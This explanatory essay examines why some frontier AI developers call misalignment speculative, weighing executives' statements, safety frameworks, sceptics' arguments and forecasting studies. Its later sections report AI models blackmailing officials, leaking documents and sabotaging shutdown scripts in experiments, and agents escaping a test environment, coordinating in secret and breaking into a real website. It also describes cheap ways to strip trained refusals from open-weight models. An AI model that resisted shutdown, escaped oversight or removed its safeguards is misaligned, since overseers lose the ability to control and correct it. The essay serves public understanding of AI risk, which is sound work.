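# Why some frontier AI developers treat misalignment as speculative

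## What developers mean when they call misalignment speculative

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, build AI models at or near the highest capability available. Their leaders disagree publicly about whether such models could one day escape human control. Executives at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have said that AI could lead to human extinction, and Elon Musk, who runs xAI, has warned of it for more than a decade. Executives at Meta and Amazon, and at Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that train large models, have called the danger overhyped, distant or theoretical. "Speculative" is a convenient label for this second view, but the people who hold it make different claims.

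### Terms

Misalignment means that an AI system pursues aims, or behaves in ways, that its developers and users did not intend. Engineers train a large model on examples and feedback rather than writing out its behaviour line by line, and training can leave it with tendencies nobody chose. Many are minor, such as a coding assistant reporting that a test passed without having run it.

Loss of control is much more serious. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* of April 2026 defines it as a situation in which people can no longer direct, modify, contain or shut down an AI system, and have no feasible way to regain that ability. An operator who notices the faulty coding assistant and turns it off has kept control. People can also lose control of a system that has no hostile aim. Meta describes organisations that rely on AI until the staff who should check it have lost the skill to do so and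 cannot step in when it malfunctions.

Misuse is harm that starts with a person using an AI system for a harmful purpose, while harm from misalignment starts with the system's own behavior. Someone who gets a model to help make a pathogen is misusing it. A model that disables its own monitoring software to finish a job, a scenario Meta now tests for, is misaligned. People who fear an AI catastrophe may have only one of these in mind. Eric Schmidt, the former chief executive of Google, said in May 2023 that AI posed an existential risk, but he has consistently stressed the danger of bad actors with powerful tools.

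A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they determine how the model responds. A developer that releases open weights lets anyone download, run and modify them. Other developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access, so they can still monitor, patch or withdraw the model.

A safety framework is a company's published policy on which severe risks it tests for and what it does if a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published an early one in September 2023. Sixteen companies promised to write their own at a summit in Seoul in May 2024, and four more have joined since. The frameworks deliberately cover few risks. The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members in mid-2025 were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) gives four criteria for including a risk: AI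 adds to it beyond what existing tools allow, the harm would be severe and widespread, a credible path leads to it, and the damage would be fast or irreversible. Developers look for such paths using threat models, which are step-by-step accounts of how a model's abilities or behaviour could lead to a specific harm.

### Four claims under one word

The strongest claim is that misalignment on a dangerous scale will not happen. Jeff Bezos, then Amazon's chief executive, said in 2018 that the idea of a "general AI overlord" was overhyped and not something to worry about, one of many such remarks the Obsolete Newsletter collected in December 2024. He spoke at a leadership forum on 20 April 2018, according to the Bush Center's *The Big Disrupters*, and CIO Dive reported that he said there he did not believe AI could conquer humans. According to PYMNTS's *Jeff Bezos*, he argued that the technology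 of the time could produce only "narrow" AI, which helps with particular tasks and does not set its own objectives, and that even a general AI would probably not begin by turning on people. He was far more worried about how people would use AI, and wanted an international treaty against uses such as automated hacking and swarms of armed micro-drones.

Only Bezos's second reason amounts to a denial. The first described the situation in 2018 and is now dated. By April 2026, Meta was testing whether its models could consistently complete, without help, software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more.

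Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, went further than Bezos in a *New Yorker* profile of November 2023. He said he had never worried about the technology, that it only processed data, and that it was "no different than how microwaves work". This is a weak argument, because someone can know how a device computes without knowing what it will do when it runs unsupervised. The interviewer objected that an autonomous robot carries risks a microwave oven does not. According to the profile, Huang also told an audience that no AI should be able to learn without a human in the loop. He may have meant that it never will or that nobody should allow it, and the second reading would imply that he did see a risk to guard against.

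Some developers make the more modest claim that the danger is too far off to matter now. In an April 2024 Q&A with The Verge about the release of Meta's Llama 3 models, Mark Zuckerberg said that nothing Meta or others would be working on in the next year was "in the ballpark" of existential risks, and immediately added, "So, I believe that we will be able to open-source it." Nick Clegg, Meta's president of global affairs, had made a similar point in July 2023, after the company announced that it would give away Llama 2. He said that many of the existential warnings concerned models that did not yet exist (Fortune, 2023). Both men used the claim to support releasing open weights.

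A claim that the danger is far off allows that it could be real, and the claim applies only for a limited time. Zuckerberg's covered one year. On the Dwarkesh Podcast the same month, he accepted that Meta would have to watch how each new model behaved and decide each time whether to release it openly, though he was optimistic about "the foreseeable future". Satya Nadella of Microsoft's position is less clear. In June 2023 he said he was "not at all worried about AGI showing up, or showing up fast", which could mean that he didn't expect artificial general intelligence (AI that rivals people across the board) soon or that its arrival didn't alarm him.

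Another claim is that misalignment is theoretical compared with misuse. Zuckerberg came close to saying this on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast. Patel asked whether he would worry about a model that lied to its developers, with billions of copies in circulation. Zuckerberg replied that Meta mostly saw hallucination, meaning confident error, and that he tried to balance "longer-term theoretical risks" against risks that exist today. The deception that worried him most was people using AI to produce misinformation, which is a form of misuse.

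Ten months later, Meta (2025) put the same ordering into company policy in its first safety framework, dated 3 February 2025. The framework covered cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons, and Meta explained that it preferred to concentrate on these urgent outcomes over a wide range of "theoretical risks" that its technology might not plausibly present. The passage does not mention misalignment or loss of control by name, but it is fair to infer that Meta meant to include them, since the framework had no section on either.

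This is a claim about priorities, and it could be right even if misalignment is a real danger. Whether it is right depends on what the same staff and money would achieve elsewhere. The claim also doesn't settle how much attention misalignment deserves as the less urgent risk. In 2025, Meta's framework set no threshold for misalignment.

The mildest claim is that the risk is real but too immature to measure. Meta relies heavily on this claim in its April 2026 text, which added loss of control to the company's framework and described threat modelling in the area as "nascent". Meta set thresholds for two failures it thought it could test for: losing the ability to evaluate a model before deployment, and losing the ability to monitor one in operation. It left others for further research, including a model that copies its own weights out of the company or acquires money and computing power for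 itself. The same section covers nuclear and radiological risks, so Meta does not reserve the "emerging" label for misalignment.

Companies that warn loudly about AI make this claim too. The Frontier Model Forum, whose members include Anthropic and OpenAI, wrote in 2025 that autonomous behaviour was a novel threat with no established assessment methods. It asked developers to allow for realistic advances in capability without "becoming overly speculative". It also said that an unlikely risk can still be credible. By that standard, a company cannot drop a risk just because it thinks the probability is low, but has to argue that no credible path to it exists.

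It matters which claim a speaker is making, because different evidence would count against each. More capable models would count against the claim that misalignment is a distant problem, and a working test would count against the claim that research on it is too immature. The claim that other harms deserve priority could be answered by comparing the harms or by showing that preparation takes few resources. Outright denial of the risk is the most vulnerable claim, because a single well-documented case of people permanently losing control of a system would refute it, but it is also the hardest to refute in advance.

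### The record up to 2024

Few leaders of the largest technology companies expressed concern openly. The Obsolete Newsletter found in December 2024 that Musk was the only current head of a Big Tech firm who had explicitly called AI an existential risk. Asked in 2016 whether fear of an AI takeover was valid or hysterical, Zuckerberg chose "more hysterical". By his April 2024 answer, he had moved from dismissing the risk to treating it as distant. Bezos softened less, saying in December 2023 that AI tools were much more likely to save people than to destroy them.

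Several chief executives avoided the subject. When Tim Cook of Apple was asked about extinction in June 2023, he called for regulation but did not answer the question. Andy Jassy of Amazon wrote to shareholders in April 2024 about the benefits of generative AI and did not mention extinction. Sundar Pichai of Google told CBS in April 2023 that the downside was, at some point, "that humanity loses control of the technology it's developing". The programme's narrator then explained this as a point about disinformation and fake images, and it is unclear whether Pichai meant it that way.

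Executives at the same company sometimes took different positions. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, signed the 2023 statement that mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, the same year Nadella made his remark. Some people's public statements also became more reassuring over time. Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in February 2015 that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. In November 2023 he said he did not think "we're all going to go extinct". His September 2024 essay on the coming age of intelligence named only one specific downside, changes in the labour market.

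The newsletter's author thinks that pressure from investors, lawyers and above all regulators explains most of the reassurance, but allows that some executives may have changed their minds as the technology developed. The quotations alone are not enough to settle the question, because they are mostly short answers to interviewers, and executives have little reason to explain their thinking fully in a short answer.

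### Who holds which position

A company's policies show what it has committed to better than interviews do. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a research organisation that studies the risks of advanced AI, lists the threat models in the twelve frameworks that companies had published by December 2025. The table below sorts the frameworks by whether they cover autonomous behaviour. The Frontier Model Forum uses that heading for both systems that act against human intentions and systems that speed up AI research by doing it themselves.

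| Company | Misuse and other harms | Autonomous behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; cyber; harmful manipulation | Misalignment; machine-learning research |
| xAI | Malicious use | Loss of control |
| Naver (South Korea) | Misuse | Loss of control |
| Anthropic | CBRN weapons; cyber | Autonomous AI research |
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber | AI self-improvement |
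| Microsoft | CBRN weapons; cyber | Advanced autonomy, including AI research |
| Amazon | CBRN weapons; cyber | Automated AI research |
| Magic (coding models) | Biological weapons; cyber | AI research; autonomous replication |
| Meta (February 2025 text) | Chemical and biological; cyber | None |
| G42 (United Arab Emirates) | Biological; cyber | None |
| Cohere (Canada) | Malicious use; harmful outputs | None |
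| Nvidia | CBRN weapons; cyber; manipulation; mass discrimination | None as a separate risk |

Eight of the twelve developers, including all six Frontier Model Forum members except Meta, had an entry for what a model might do on its own. Only Google DeepMind, xAI and Naver explicitly named misalignment or loss of control.

The French developer Mistral is not among the twelve, and neither is any Chinese company, although Chinese developers such as DeepSeek are among the leading publishers of open weights. Their absence means that METR counted no framework from them by that date, but it isn't evidence that they think misalignment is impossible. Cohere has a framework, but it deals with harms such as malware, child sexual exploitation, illegal discrimination and insecure code. METR notes that Cohere and Nvidia both concentrate on risks in particular domains rather than solely on catastrophes.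 Nvidia also uses a system's level of autonomy as one factor in setting its risk category, which fits badly with Huang's comparison to a microwave.

Meta's row in METR's table was out of date within four months, though Zuckerberg's tone has changed less than his company's policy. Knapp (2026) reported in *Mark Zuckerberg Is 'Skeptical' of Silicon Valley Approach to AI* that in July 2026 Zuckerberg complained that the discourse from many other labs was "overwhelmingly filled with doom" and called for more realism. Zuckerberg also said that no single superintelligence could be aligned with everyone at once. That is an objection to one proposed remedy, a single benevolent system, and a person could hold it while worrying a great deal about loss of control.

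### Leaving a risk out and denying it

A developer may leave a risk out of its policy because it doubts the risk, cannot yet test for it, deals with it elsewhere, or has not got round to it, so the omission alone does not show that the developer denies the risk. G42, for instance, calls its two categories an initial list. Anthropic's executives are among those who say AI could cause extinction, yet METR's summary of the company's 2025 policy has no separate entry for misalignment. Amazon's founder dismissed AI overlords, yet Amazon's policy, like Anthropic's, has an entry for automated AI research.

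Meta's omission in February 2025 is better evidence of an attitude than the other omissions because the company gave a reason, which was partly about plausibility and not just focus. Meta's claim was still much weaker than Bezos's. "May not plausibly" present a risk is a hedge, and Meta expected in the same document to revise its list as the technology changed.

### Five explanations

Why some companies took these positions while close rivals did not is a separate question from whether they were right. There are five main explanations, and more than one can be true of the same company:

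- Sincere technical disagreement: some researchers, of whom Yann LeCun, for years Meta's best-known AI scientist, is the most prominent, think that present methods will not produce systems able to escape human control, and their employers repeat that judgement.
- A business built on open weights: a company that cannot monitor or recall a model after release has reason to play down dangers that would require it to do so.
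- Competitive positioning: a company can win customers, recruits and political friends by presenting itself as the practical alternative to rivals who talk of catastrophe.
- Avoidance of regulation: a company that concedes a grave danger gives legislators grounds for binding rules and courts grounds for liability, so it has an incentive to call the danger hypothetical.
- Differing research cultures: laboratories recruit from different professional networks with different standards of evidence, and an argument that one staff finds compelling can strike another as science fiction.

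## The technical case for doubting the risk

Sincere technical disagreement can explain a company's position only if an informed person could reach that position from the evidence. People who doubt that AI will escape human control mostly rely on four arguments, which concern the nature of intelligence, how far present models are from dangerous ones, the lack of observed cases, and the commercial pressure on developers to build products that behave well. Any one of these arguments can fail without weakening the others.

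### Intelligence without ambition

LeCun won the 2018 Turing Award, one of computing's highest honours, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, both of whom now warn about AI. Whether he held his view before he had a commercial interest in it matters for judging his motives, but not for judging the argument. He set it out in 2023, as Meta's chief AI scientist, in TIME's *Yann LeCun*:

- Intelligence does not bring a desire to take over. That desire evolved in social species with hierarchies. Orangutans are intelligent but not social, and have no wish to dominate anyone.
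- Large language models, the technology behind ChatGPT and its rivals, will not reach human-level intelligence through greater size and more training data.
- Engineers can give later, more capable systems fixed objectives, so that by construction a system cannot produce an output that breaks its guardrails.
- Conclusion: present systems are too limited to take over, and their successors will have neither the wish nor the ability to break their rules.

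The usual reply to the point about ambition is a theory called instrumental convergence, which *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) explains step by step. People find it hard to state exactly what they want from a machine, as King Midas did when he asked for everything he touched to turn to gold and then could not eat. Whatever goal the machine ends up with, it can pursue that goal better if it keeps running, gains resources and stops anyone from changing the goal. A machine that can also improve itself may quickly become far more capable than its makers. When they then try to correct it or switch it off, it has a reason to resist and may be able to succeed.

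Instrumental convergence does not depend on ambition, since a system might resist shutdown only because it cannot finish its job once it is off. LeCun is probably right that intelligence and the wish to dominate are separate, but his opponents can agree with him and still worry. A better objection to the theory than his orangutan example is that training may not produce the kind of system it describes, one that pursues its goal single-mindedly and plans far ahead.

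LeCun's premise about guardrails is a prediction about engineering that nobody has done. He told TIME that researchers did not yet have a good design for a superintelligent system, and so had not begun to work out how to make one safe. He thought writing the guardrails would be manageable because they resemble laws for people. But people break laws and find loopholes in them, and legislators amend laws after seeing how they fail. The premise also doesn't cover today's language models, because developers shape their behaviour mainly through training, which makes a forbidden output less likely but doesn't rule it out.

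He also compared AI to jet airliners, which engineers made safe over decades of careful testing. TIME's editors added a note that thousands of passengers had died during this trial and error. Aviation survived those failures and engineers learned from them, but people who fear loss of control doubt that anyone would get the chance to learn from a comparable failure with a superintelligent system.

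LeCun's premise about language models has held up better, with one large exception that he acknowledges. *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026) contains a transcript of his keynote at the United Nations' Open Source Week, which he gave after leaving Meta and starting a company that is betting on a different kind of AI. LeCun said that language models were good at storing and repeating knowledge but "not very smart", and that human-level intelligence would take much longer than two or three years. He made an exception for coding and mathematics, where computers can check answers automatically and models can invent new things "a little bit".

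The exception matters because a misbehaving agent would first have to get past other software. Breaking into a server, hiding activity from a log and copying a program to another machine are coding tasks, and a model needs little grasp of the physical world to do them. LeCun's doubts carry more weight on whether such a system could keep running against determined opposition. It would need chips, power stations and repairs, which belong to the physical world, and he thinks language models handle that world badly.

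### The argument from distance

Some people accept that a future AI might be dangerous but think developers should wait to act until the danger is nearer and better understood. They argue that no present model could escape human control even if it tried, that models improve gradually enough for people to see the danger coming, and that safeguards designed for systems nobody has built are largely guesswork. Zuckerberg and Clegg used a version of this argument to defend open release in 2023 and 2024.

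The most persuasive part of the technical case is the claim that people will have many chances to step in. Swoboda and colleagues call this the Checkpoints for Intervention Argument and trace it through several popular writings. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote that the way to deal with a malevolent, all-powerful computer was not to build one. Blake Richards and his co-authors argued in 2023 that a superintelligence would depend on people for energy, chips and data centres, and so would try to preserve them. It could do without people only if the whole economy were automated, and society would pass many milestones before then and could reconsider at each.

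Swoboda and colleagues accept that there will be checkpoints but do not trust the later ones. A system that far exceeds people at planning and persuasion could make money on financial markets, impersonate people and sway public opinion, and so get what it needs without anyone knowingly granting it. The useful checkpoints are therefore the early ones, before anyone builds such a system. A company can use them only if it has decided in advance what to look for and how to respond, which is the purpose of a safety framework. So the argument from distance supports writing loss of control into a framework early, with a threshold that current models do not reach.

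Waiting also works only if the warning comes early enough to develop a remedy. If researchers need ten years to learn how to supervise systems more capable than themselves, and clear signs of danger appear three years before the danger does, research that begins with those signs will finish seven years too late. Nobody knows either number, so anyone who argues for waiting has to explain why the warning would come early enough.

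Forecasts of AI progress have sometimes been wrong. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes a 2022 tournament that asked when an AI would first win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Superforecasters, generalists with strong records of prediction, expected it in 2035, and AI experts expected it in 2030. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both announced gold-medal scores in July 2025, earlier than either group had expected, though one early result in a mathematics contest is weak evidence about when a model could escape control.

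Nothing on the public record contradicts Zuckerberg's own estimate of April 2024, but it expired after a year.

### The argument from evidence

In April 2025, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the fullest case for demanding evidence in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They compare AI to electricity, but say that calling it normal "is not to understate its impact" (quoted in Berkman Klein Center, 2025). They object to treating AI as something like a separate species, whether out of hope or fear.

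They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, and they give the word a precise meaning. A risk is speculative if it may turn out to be zero and further research could show whether it is. Their example is the asteroid YR4, which astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032. The asteroid was either on course or it wasn't, and further measurements settled the matter. Nuclear war is different, because no measurement made today could reveal whether it will happen. Their argument about misalignment runs roughly as follows:

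- Nobody has observed a path from misalignment to catastrophe, and the case for one relies on thought experiments about systems that do not exist.
- Research can show whether the path is real.
- Drastic measures that assume superintelligent AI will be hard to control would do serious harm if AI turns out to be a normal technology.
- Conclusion: governments should work on reducing the uncertainty and on making society resilient, and should not adopt drastic measures for the sake of this risk.

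Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the median outcome. They do not claim that the risk is zero, and they decline to put numbers on probabilities. They also expect ordinary commercial caution to catch many failures, because a company will not let a system run anything important until it has done well at less important work. A system that took its instructions absurdly literally would fail at that stage.

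Zuckerberg said in August 2026 that he was more worried about centralisation than about any specific risk that others were discussing (Axios, *Zuckerberg*, 2026). He also wrote that a policy delaying American model releases by even a month could endanger the country's lead.

*AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project's reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, argues that speculative risks can't be marked off as a category and given low priority. It also argues that control is not enough without alignment, so restricting what a system can do would not make it safe to use if it had the wrong aims.

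The best reason to side with the forecasters is that a large-scale loss of control could happen only once, so anyone who waits to observe the whole path will also observe the catastrophe. But this reasoning would also justify action against any irreversible disaster, however fanciful. The Frontier Model Forum's requirement of a credible path is one way to exclude fanciful cases. Researchers can also look separately for each stage of a path to catastrophe, such as deceiving a supervisor, disabling a monitor or entering a system without permission. A demand for evidence is reasonable if evidence about the early stages can satisfy it.

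A related argument is that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes. Swoboda and colleagues found little support for it. California's governor signed several bills on deepfakes and other current problems while vetoing one on catastrophic risk, and the Biden administration's executive order on AI covered bias, fraud and lost jobs. Swoboda and colleagues acknowledge some trade-offs. Money spent on removing bias from training data, for instance, would do little to prevent extinction.

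Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strong against pausing development or banning open weights, both of which would have serious downsides if the risk turned out not to be real. It is a much weaker defence of a company that leaves loss of control out of its safety framework, because Narayanan and Kapoor want research that reduces uncertainty, and testing models for deception or sabotage is that kind of research.

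### The argument from incentives

In September 2026, during a dispute among developers over whether to slow down, Zuckerberg argued that the market would deal with misalignment. He reasoned that people will not use an agent (an AI system that carries out tasks with little supervision) if it ignores what they ask. A company that builds unreliable agents will therefore lose customers, and it will face lawsuits if its agents do damage. He concluded that developers already have strong reasons to fix misalignment and do not need a general slowdown. "Any lab that doesn't focus on alignment will fall behind," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Zuckerberg rejects calls to slow AI boom*. He gave the example of Meta's Muse system, which the company held back for several months while it worked on safety and security.

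This is a good argument about everyday failures. A customer whose coding assistant lies about test results will eventually notice and can switch to a rival. But the argument assumes that misalignment is a present engineering problem that decides which companies succeed, which is hard to reconcile with calling it theoretical.

The argument that commercial pressure will correct misalignment is weaker for failures that customers cannot see or that harm other people. A model that behaves well only when observed will pass a customer's trial. An agent may also do what its user wants while harming someone who is not a customer and so cannot take their business elsewhere. Competition rewards speed as well as reliability, so a company may release an agent with a known flaw if it expects a rival to release one first.

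Liability can cover harm to outsiders, but usually only after the harm has happened. Hindustan Times notes that in August 2026 Meta agreed to pay billions of dollars to settle claims that it had designed Facebook and Instagram to be addictive to children. The settlement does not prove the claims, but if they were true, the threat of lawsuits had not prevented years of harm. A later payment would not remedy a loss of control that people could not reverse.

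Zuckerberg seems to accept that customers cannot judge everything themselves. He also called for "a larger and more diverse ecosystem of evaluators" and said that Meta's AI division already used outside reviewers.

### Experiments and incidents in 2025 and 2026

Researchers have begun to test for the behaviour that instrumental convergence predicts. *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), an Anthropic study, placed sixteen models from several developers in simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals and access to email, and then created a conflict, such as a plan to replace the model. In at least some runs, models from every developer acted against the company, for instance by blackmailing an official or leaking confidential documents. The study deliberately left the models few other options, and it reported no such case in real use.

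In another 2025 experiment, the non-profit Palisade Research found that some leading models sabotaged a script that would have switched them off before they finished a task. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found that this resistance disappeared when the instructions stated clearly that shutdown took priority over the task. The models had apparently been weighing two conflicting instructions rather than trying to preserve themselves.

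The incidents of 2026 are harder to set aside because the targets were real. In July, OpenAI disclosed that agents under test had escaped their testing environment and broken into another company's website. OpenAI's technical report of August 2026 dates the attack to 11–13 July and says the company identified its own agents as the likely attackers on 20 July. The victim had announced the break-in four days earlier. METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. METR judged that the agents mainly wanted to learn how the test was scoring them. Anthropic also disclosed in July that its models had breached three outside organisations during security tests that staff had misconfigured.

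Neither company permanently lost control of a system, and in Meta's terms these were not cases of loss of control at all, because people could still stop the agents. The agents were being tested on their hacking ability, so breaking into things was close to what their developers had asked them to do. METR's account gives no sign that the agents sought power or tried to survive. The incidents also don't show whether a system could withstand attempts to shut it down.

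Incidents involving AI agents weaken some of the arguments for doubt. LeCun may be right that AI has no urge to dominate, but hundreds of agents broke into a company's website without such an urge, apparently to learn about their score. They used coding skill, which he exempts from his criticism of language models. His claim about guardrails remains untested, because nobody has built the kind of system he has in mind.

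The argument that disaster is distant is somewhat weaker now, though mainly for the early steps toward it. By July 2026, agents could leave a test environment and work together without permission, and their developer took a week to identify them. They were still far from being able to run indefinitely without human help. It is still reasonable to believe that this last step is distant, but no longer reasonable to assume that all the earlier steps are.

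Since Narayanan and Kapoor wrote, researchers have seen AI systems resist shutdown, blackmail people in simulations and enter real systems without permission. Critics of Narayanan and Kapoor can now support part of their case with recorded incidents instead of thought experiments. Nobody has seen these behaviours combine into a catastrophe, so the risk of one remains speculative in the sense the two use.

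The incidents also show a limit of the argument from incentives. OpenAI had strong commercial reasons to keep its agents from attacking another company, but the agents did so anyway during testing, before any customer could have complained. Meta's delay of Muse is an example of the caution that Zuckerberg says the market produces, but it is weak evidence for a general rule because it is a single case and the account comes from Meta, which benefits from it.

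### Where sceptics and the concerned part ways

If doubt about the risk came mainly from ignorance, a long conversation with well-informed opponents should reduce it. The Forecasting Research Institute tested this in April and May 2023 and published the results in March 2024. Rosenberg and colleagues recruited eleven sceptics (nine superforecasters and two domain experts) and eleven people concerned about AI, mostly AI safety researchers and generalist researchers who knew the field. Over eight weeks the participants read, made forecasts, debated online and met the other side in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

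The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. The researchers defined this as human extinction or a collapse that kept the population below a million, or the economy below $1 trillion a year, for at least a million years. The table gives the median answers.

| Question | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, first forecast | 0.10% | 25% |
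| Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, final forecast | 0.12% | 20% |
| AI kills more than 60% of humanity within five years, before 2100 | 1% | 32% |
| AI outperforms people in over 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 | 90% | 88% |
| At least one of several very bad outcomes from AI in the next thousand years | 30% | 40% |
| Year when AI displaces humans as the main force shaping the future | 2450 | 2045 |

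The two sides hardly converged, although each could summarise the other's arguments well. Six of the concerned participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them attributed the change to how policymakers and the public had responded to AI rather than to the debate. Both sides expected AI to surpass people at most cognitive work this century. They disagreed about what would happen next, including how often such systems would develop dangerous goals, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond.

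The researchers also looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers would be known by 2030 and would change people's minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could replicate itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and the median concerned participant 25%. If it happened, the median sceptic's forecast of catastrophe would rise about tenfold, to 1%. Even so, the researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant. Some of the remaining gap came from general outlook. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, and distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned participants reasoned from what happened to other species when humans arrived.

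The study was small, it dates from 2023, and the researchers chose participants because they disagreed about the risk. The concerned participants were recruited largely through recommendations from the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from people close to the effective altruism movement. The study is still good evidence that informed people without a commercial interest in AI can think the risk is very low, because the sceptics were mostly chosen for their forecasting records.

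But many of the sceptics did not see a low probability as a reason to do nothing. One said that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". Their median forecast was a 1% chance that AI would kill more than 60% of humanity before 2100. With a population of eight billion, that is an expected toll of at least 48 million people. The forecast covers misuse as well as misalignment, so only some of that toll would come from loss of control, but even a small share would be worth preparing for.

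A much larger study, *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026), used language models to analyse the arguments about AI that guests made on the Lex Fridman podcast between April 2018 and March 2026. Two models independently broke each speaker's case into premises, and a third reconciled the results. On existential risk, the study found 87 optimistic conclusions and 106 pessimistic ones. It compared 9,182 pairs of opposing arguments, classified 82% as true contradictions, and traced each contradiction to its root, a disagreement that did not depend on another.

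| Type of premise | Share of root disagreements | Share expected from how often speakers used it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal (how one thing leads to another) | 40.1% | 28.6% |
| Forecast | 25.7% | 10.7% |
| Present fact | 19.0% | 38.6% |
| Value | 11.1% | 16.6% |

Two-thirds of the roots of disagreement were about mechanisms or the future. Comparatively few were about values or the present state of the technology, and the small remainder were about definitions. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, fit this pattern. Both regard extinction as unacceptable, but LeCun expects capabilities to arrive gradually, countermeasures to follow each breakthrough as they have in the past, and widespread good AI systems to make failures recoverable. Yampolskiy thinks that systems will keep improving and modifying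 themselves, and that an existential failure allows no second chance.

LeCun's reasoning is also common among optimists. Ten speakers argued that there was no credible near-term path to superintelligence, and six arguments relied on the idea that AI lacks harmful drives because it is designed rather than evolved. The most common pessimistic mechanism was a misaligned superintelligence whose goals leave no place for humans, which appeared in fourteen arguments by twelve speakers.

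The study covers only the guests of one podcast, and language models did most of the classification, although two human reviewers accepted 196 of 200 reasoning chains without reservation. Koçak and colleagues say they did not judge whether the arguments were sound or why anyone made them. A speaker with a financial motive could give the same chain of premises as one without. The results are compatible with sincere disagreement, but they can't show that a particular executive is sincere.

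### Which arguments remain defensible

An informed person can still think catastrophe from misalignment is very unlikely. LeCun's doubt that language models alone will lead to human-level intelligence is a reasonable forecast, although their progress in coding has made it less reassuring than it was in 2023. It would also be hard in practice for an AI to survive without human help, which is a good reason for doubt whether or not LeCun is right about ambition.

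Narayanan and Kapoor's case against drastic policy is the strongest of the four arguments. It does not depend on the risk being zero, and evidence that AI systems sometimes misbehave does not show what the downsides of a pause or a ban would be. A company can oppose such measures and still test its own models for loss of control without contradicting itself.

The argument from distance is defensible only with a time limit and a way to detect when that limit has passed. The argument from incentives holds for failures that paying customers can see, but should carry little weight for other failures. None of these arguments justifies the confidence of Bezos or Huang, whose remarks allow almost no chance that they are wrong.

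Someone who finds these arguments persuasive would have reason to oppose a slowdown and to spend more on cyberattacks and biological weapons than on misalignment. They would have much less reason to leave loss of control out of a safety framework, because testing for it requires relatively few resources and would show whether their doubts were still justified. Meta left loss of control out of its February 2025 framework, a choice that was easier to defend on technical grounds then than it would have been after July 2026.

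## Open weights and the loss of control after release

Meta was the only Frontier Model Forum member whose 2025 framework did not cover what a model might do on its own, although the technical arguments for doubting misalignment were available to every developer. It was also the member that published the weights of its best models. Publishing weights ends most of a developer's control over a model, so a company that relies on open release has a commercial reason to play down any danger that requires such control.

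### What a developer gives up

A developer that hosts its own model runs every copy on its own computers, so it can read users' requests and the model's answers, close an account or change the model quickly. In April 2026, Meta listed typical safeguards for a hosted model with dangerous hacking skills: software that screens requests and answers, strict limits on the number of requests, identity checks, logs, and monitoring for abuse. These all run on the developer's machines, so they don't apply when someone downloads the weights and runs the model elsewhere.

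| Control | Hosted model | Published weights |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and look for abuse | Only the person running a copy sees how it behaves |
| Filters on requests and answers | The developer runs them | Each operator decides whether to run any |
| Refusals trained into the model | Users have to trick the model to get round them | Operators can train them away |
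| Patches | Reach every user at once | Reach only operators who install the new version |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off | Existing copies keep working |
| Terms of use | The developer can close an account | The developer can sue, if it finds the offender |

After the weights of Meta's first LLaMA model leaked, Hawley (2023), a Republican senator, and his Democratic colleague Richard Blumenthal told Meta that, at least at that stage, developers could update and control centralised models against abuse more effectively than open ones. They reported that ChatGPT refused to write a note in which the user posed as someone's son to ask for money, but LLaMA wrote it.

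Refusals are the one safeguard that comes with the weights, because developers train them into the model, but they are easy to remove. Developers first train a model on an enormous amount of text, which gives it most of its knowledge, and then train it much more briefly on how to behave. This second stage changes how the model responds far more than what it knows. Anyone with the weights can briefly train the model again on examples of compliance, which removes the refusals but keeps the knowledge.

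Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023) that training on ten examples, at a cost of less than 20 cents, broke the safeguards of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a hosted model that OpenAI let customers train further. OpenAI could still respond because it was running the retrained copies. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) reported that a determined person could strip the safeguards from the best open models of the time in 45 minutes for under $2.50.

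Arditi, Obeso and colleagues studied 13 open chat models in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024). In each model, a single pattern in the numbers it computes while reading a request largely determined whether it refused. When the researchers suppressed that pattern, the models stopped refusing most harmful requests and kept nearly all their other abilities.

Further training can also weaken good behaviour by accident. Qi and colleagues found that even harmless training data eroded safeguards somewhat. A company that adapts an open model to its own business could therefore undo some of the training that made the model honest or willing to accept shutdown.

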